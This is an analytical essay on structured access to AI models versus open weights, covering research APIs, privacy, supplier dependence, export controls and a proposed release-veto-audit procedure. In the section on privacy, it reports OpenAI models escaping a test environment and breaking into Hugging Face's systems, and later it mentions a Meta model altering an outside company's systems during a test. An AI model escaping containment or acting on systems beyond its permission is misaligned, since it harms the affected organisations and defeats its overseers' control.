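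Most tests of what a model can do required only its answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at an answer, often required inspecting and changing the model's internals. Researchers dropped some projects because they couldn't get enough access to the most capable models. Other researchers could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because the developer hadn't disclosed how it built the model. The review of published work probably understates the problem, since it can't include studies that nobody could carry out.

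Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer trusted researchers a "research API". It would let them fine-tune the model, see the probabilities the model assigns to words, and compare related models of different sizes. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat a study. The recommended core features don't include access to the model's internals, though Bucknall and Trager expect this to become important if interpretability methods mature. Shevlane suggests that developers could provide some of this access by running researchers' analysis tools on the model and sending back the results.

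Deeper access also makes copying easier. For a model like DialoGPT, an API that shows probabilities gives out 50,257 numbers at each step instead of one word fragment, so someone distilling the model could learn more from each answer. A developer therefore has to restrict a research API to people it has checked.

A research API could restore most of what outside testers lose and part of what interpretability researchers lose, but it can't make them independent, because the developer still chooses who qualifies and can end a study by withdrawing the model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, a researcher halfway through an experiment on it would have had to wait until July to continue. Shevlane proposes that governments require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, which would at least stop a company from excluding its critics.

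### Privacy, and defenders whom the filters refuse

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, reports that staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days.

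Later accounts changed the story slightly. Fortune (2026) quotes a second Hugging Face report, which identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it. By November, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a technology executive was saying that Hugging Face couldn't get access to sufficiently capable models. Hugging Face did have access, but the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

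Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident. The case is good evidence that filters can fail defenders who are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that only open weights can help, because Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an attempt to get vetted access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, after checking his identity. If Hugging Face had registered in advance, a hosted service could have restored most of what the company lost. Applying during the attack, which lasted over a weekend, might have taken longer than the analysis.

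Privacy is harder to restore. Running GLM-5.2 locally kept the attacker's data, including the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, on Hugging Face's systems. A hosted service that checks requests has to read them. In its June statement on the shutdown, Anthropic acknowledged that keeping Fable's traffic for 30 days puts it at some disadvantage with customers, but said it needs the data to study attacks on its safeguards.

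A developer could reduce the intrusion by running its filters automatically inside sealed hardware and keeping only the conversations they flag. It would then be less likely to notice an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. Some customers are not allowed to send their data out under any terms. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data and regulated work among the professional uses for which open models remain important. For these customers, a hosted model can replace an open one only if it runs on machines they control.

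### Depending on one supplier

The June shutdown showed how quickly a customer can lose a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes later. 9to5Mac reported that users' open sessions ended with an error, and businesses that had built Fable into their software had to switch to another model.

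Security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos were among those who asked the government to reverse the order. They argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

A more ordinary form of dependence is having to accept a supplier's prices. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says it cut its coding costs by 90%. Without a usable alternative, the bank would have had to pay what the suppliers asked.

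Deeper hosted access does little about this. A contract can require a developer to give notice before raising its price or retiring a model, but it can't override a government order. Using two hosted suppliers helps if they are in different countries or if the order names only one. A downloaded model is the most reliable backup, even if it is less capable, because nobody can switch it off. It doesn't guarantee access to the next version, though, as companies that relied on Alibaba's open models learned when Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship.

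### Whether open weights spread power

Critics say that structured access centralises power in the developers, who have commercial motives and may not have to justify their decisions to anyone. The first of Shevlane's two replies uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over what other people do. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it as they like, but gets no say in how anybody else uses it. "Democratising" AI can mean that many people use it or that people decide together how it should be used. Publishing the weights lets many people use the model but makes it harder to govern collectively, because users can ignore whatever the group decides.

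Shevlane's second argument is that wide availability may help people who already have power. When handcuffs became widely available, the police benefited most because they had the legal authority to arrest people. An employer can use AI to watch its staff, but an employee can't simply start using it to watch the boss. Shevlane adds that a developer who controls access could refuse a government that wanted the model for political repression.

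The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026. The signatories argued that if a few closed models have the most advanced abilities, each becomes a single point of failure. They said that outsiders can't see such a model's faults and its customers can't easily leave, whereas open weights let many companies compete and let customers keep control of their data and whatever they build. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful copying through narrower laws that leave ordinary distillation alone.

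Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed the letter at the start. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, had not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, but Anthropic was still not among them. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing anything, which may explain why companies with mostly closed models signed.

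Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes giving models away as a familiar business strategy, in which a company lowers the price of one product to sell more of whatever people use with it. These interests are a reason to read each side's claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

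Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he agreed that they widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

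Shevlane is right that downloading a model doesn't give people a vote, but he says little about the influence they gain from being able to leave. If customers can switch to a model they run themselves, a host has to be more careful about its prices, refusals and use of their data, even though they have no formal say in any of these. This is the strongest part of the letter's argument. The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance software better than a general model, which can help a tenant as well as a landlord. A hosted model can help the tenant too, so having the weights matters most when the host would refuse, charge too much or have to shut down.

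The June order also complicates Shevlane's hope that a developer could refuse a repressive government, because a company that can withdraw a model in an evening can also be ordered to. Neither policy gives a say to the people whom misuse would harm, many of whom aren't users. They get one only through public rules that bind the developer before release. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or civil-society bodies set standards for who may use which abilities. Amodei's tests would be one way to start. The two sides therefore agree more about public rules than about who should hold the weights.

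### How governments regulate weights and outputs

Governments have drawn the line between weights and outputs in quite different places.

| Measure | Weights the developer keeps | Published weights | Answers from a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Export licence above a training threshold | Exempt | Not covered |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence needed for any foreign national | Not covered | Covered |
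| China's draft, October 2026 | Export ban or licence for certain models | Exempt if already public; simpler licences for other open-source exports | API, web and app access not covered |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for general-purpose models | Fewer duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk | The duties of the model that produces them |

The US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025. The rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to export these weights unless an exception applied. Published weights were exempt. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export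 Controls Directive”*, 2026).

A year later the department went much further, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Just Security thinks the order was probably based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product.

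Published weights have mostly stayed outside American controls. In July 2026, officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety review apparently excluded open weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no sense in reviewing that version less strictly. He wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory for both open and closed models and to ban models that fail.

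China's draft of 16 October 2026 is stricter about weights than about outputs. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other advanced models would need a licence. The tests include having at least two trillion weights, ranking in the world's top ten and, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), using $10^{26}$ operations in training. The reports differ on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", while Shivam lists them separately.

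Under the draft, running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but foreigners could still use it through an API, website or app. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, so the rules wouldn't cover existing copies of Kimi K3, even though the model exceeds the size threshold. An equally large successor might need a licence, though the government promises simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. The consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies from the start, while the government decides on the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

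The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether developers offer them for download or through an API. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the documentation requirement if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figure. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

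Article 93 also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in hours, but if it has published the weights, it can only remove its own download page and ask other sites to remove theirs. Nobody can reliably enforce rules about who uses the existing copies, for what purpose, or with which safeguards left on. An earlier Just Security article concludes that export controls on open models would be porous, and recommends matching the form of release to each model's risks.

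MacCarthy answers that a ban could still reach the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. The effect would depend on the size of the model. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on an ordinary disk, but holding them in fast memory takes at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent those, and a cloud company can refuse. A model with 32 billion weights, also stored at 4 bits each, needs only 16 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer. Banning such a model would stop law-abiding companies and inconvenience casual users, but it would barely hinder a determined attacker. Rules that apply before publication have a much better chance of keeping the model from attackers.

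### Who proposes, who can veto and who audits

Whatever the law requires, a developer needs a procedure for its own decisions. One workable version gives the jobs to different people.

**Proposal.** The team that wants a release lists the recipients, the purpose and the test results in a written request, and explains why a more limited form of access wouldn't be enough.

**Veto.** Three people judge the request: the head of security, the head of safety research and a reviewer from outside the company. None of them should earn a bonus from the product. The voting rule matters more than it might seem, for example if each reviewer independently gets one request in ten wrong.

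| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous request | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Releasing weights should require all three votes. Under this rule, the developer would refuse about a quarter of safe requests, but it can reconsider those later. The same rule makes sense for a single output that could defeat a defence many people rely on. Two votes are enough for decisions that the developer can reverse, such as admitting a new group of users. The real odds would be worse than those in the table, because reviewers who read the same test report will tend to make the same mistakes. DeepSeek's ethics committee has this weakness unless it invites outsiders.

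An outside auditor should repeat some of the tests with its own questions, including on a fine-tuned version of the model, and check a sample of refusals and approvals against the logs. It should report to a regulator or publish its findings, so that the company can't hide them. Bucknall and Trager cite a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% supported measures such as outside audits.

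**Appeal.** A refused user should get a reason, a way to prove who they are and a decision from someone who didn't make the first one. This is affordable even for a very large service. If filters wrongly block 50,000 requests a day and 1% of those users appeal, handling the 500 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 11 full-time staff. Appeals about a live attack should go first and be answered within an hour or two. If the company refuses again, an outside panel should be able to hear the larger cases, such as when a university has lost access for its research.

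**Emergency withdrawal.** Any one of the three reviewers, or the engineer on duty, should be able to stop a hosted model or one of its abilities immediately. The stop should be as narrow as the danger allows, with a weaker model taking over where possible. It should end after 72 hours unless two of the three reviewers confirm it, because otherwise one nervous or malicious person could keep a service that hospitals depend on shut down. If a government orders the stop, the company has to obey but can ask for written reasons and a narrower scope. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Users with contracts have reason to want the company's own process to meet those standards too.

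Published weights have no emergency withdrawal, so the developer should write its warnings to the people most at risk before the release.

### Two requests

Suppose a group of hospitals asks for the full weights of a hosted model so that it can analyse patient records on its own machines and its researchers can study how the model makes diagnoses. The model is no better than public models at biology but clearly better at finding flaws in software. The product team supports the request because the hospitals are reputable and would pay well. The head of security votes no because an intruder who stole the weights from even a well-meaning hospital would have the model's cyber abilities permanently.

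The developer then looks for a smaller release that meets the same needs. It offers to run the model on sealed hardware inside the hospitals, so that records stay on site and only the model's answers leave the hardware. It also agrees to run the researchers' analysis tools on the model and return the results. The hospitals can appeal if this is too slow or too expensive, and the panel may tell the developer to improve the offer. The refusal should be reviewed, perhaps in six months or as soon as someone else publishes comparable weights.

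The second request comes at two o'clock on a Saturday morning from a company under attack. It asks the hosted model to work out from the company's logs how the intruder got in. The output filter blocks the answer because it contains attack code. The company had registered its security team months earlier, so the reviewer on duty can confirm who is asking. The reviewer loosens the filter for that team for 48 hours, but only for explaining the attack and closing the security holes, and the auditor checks the case afterwards.

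While reading the logs, the model finds that the intruder used a previously unknown flaw in a widely used program. The company needs to know how to protect itself, and the reviewer can release that information. A working demonstration of the flaw would endanger everyone else who runs the program, so releasing it requires all three votes, and it should go first to the program's maintainers. If the wrong person turns out to be using the company's account, the developer can close it at once, but that person keeps the answers already sent.
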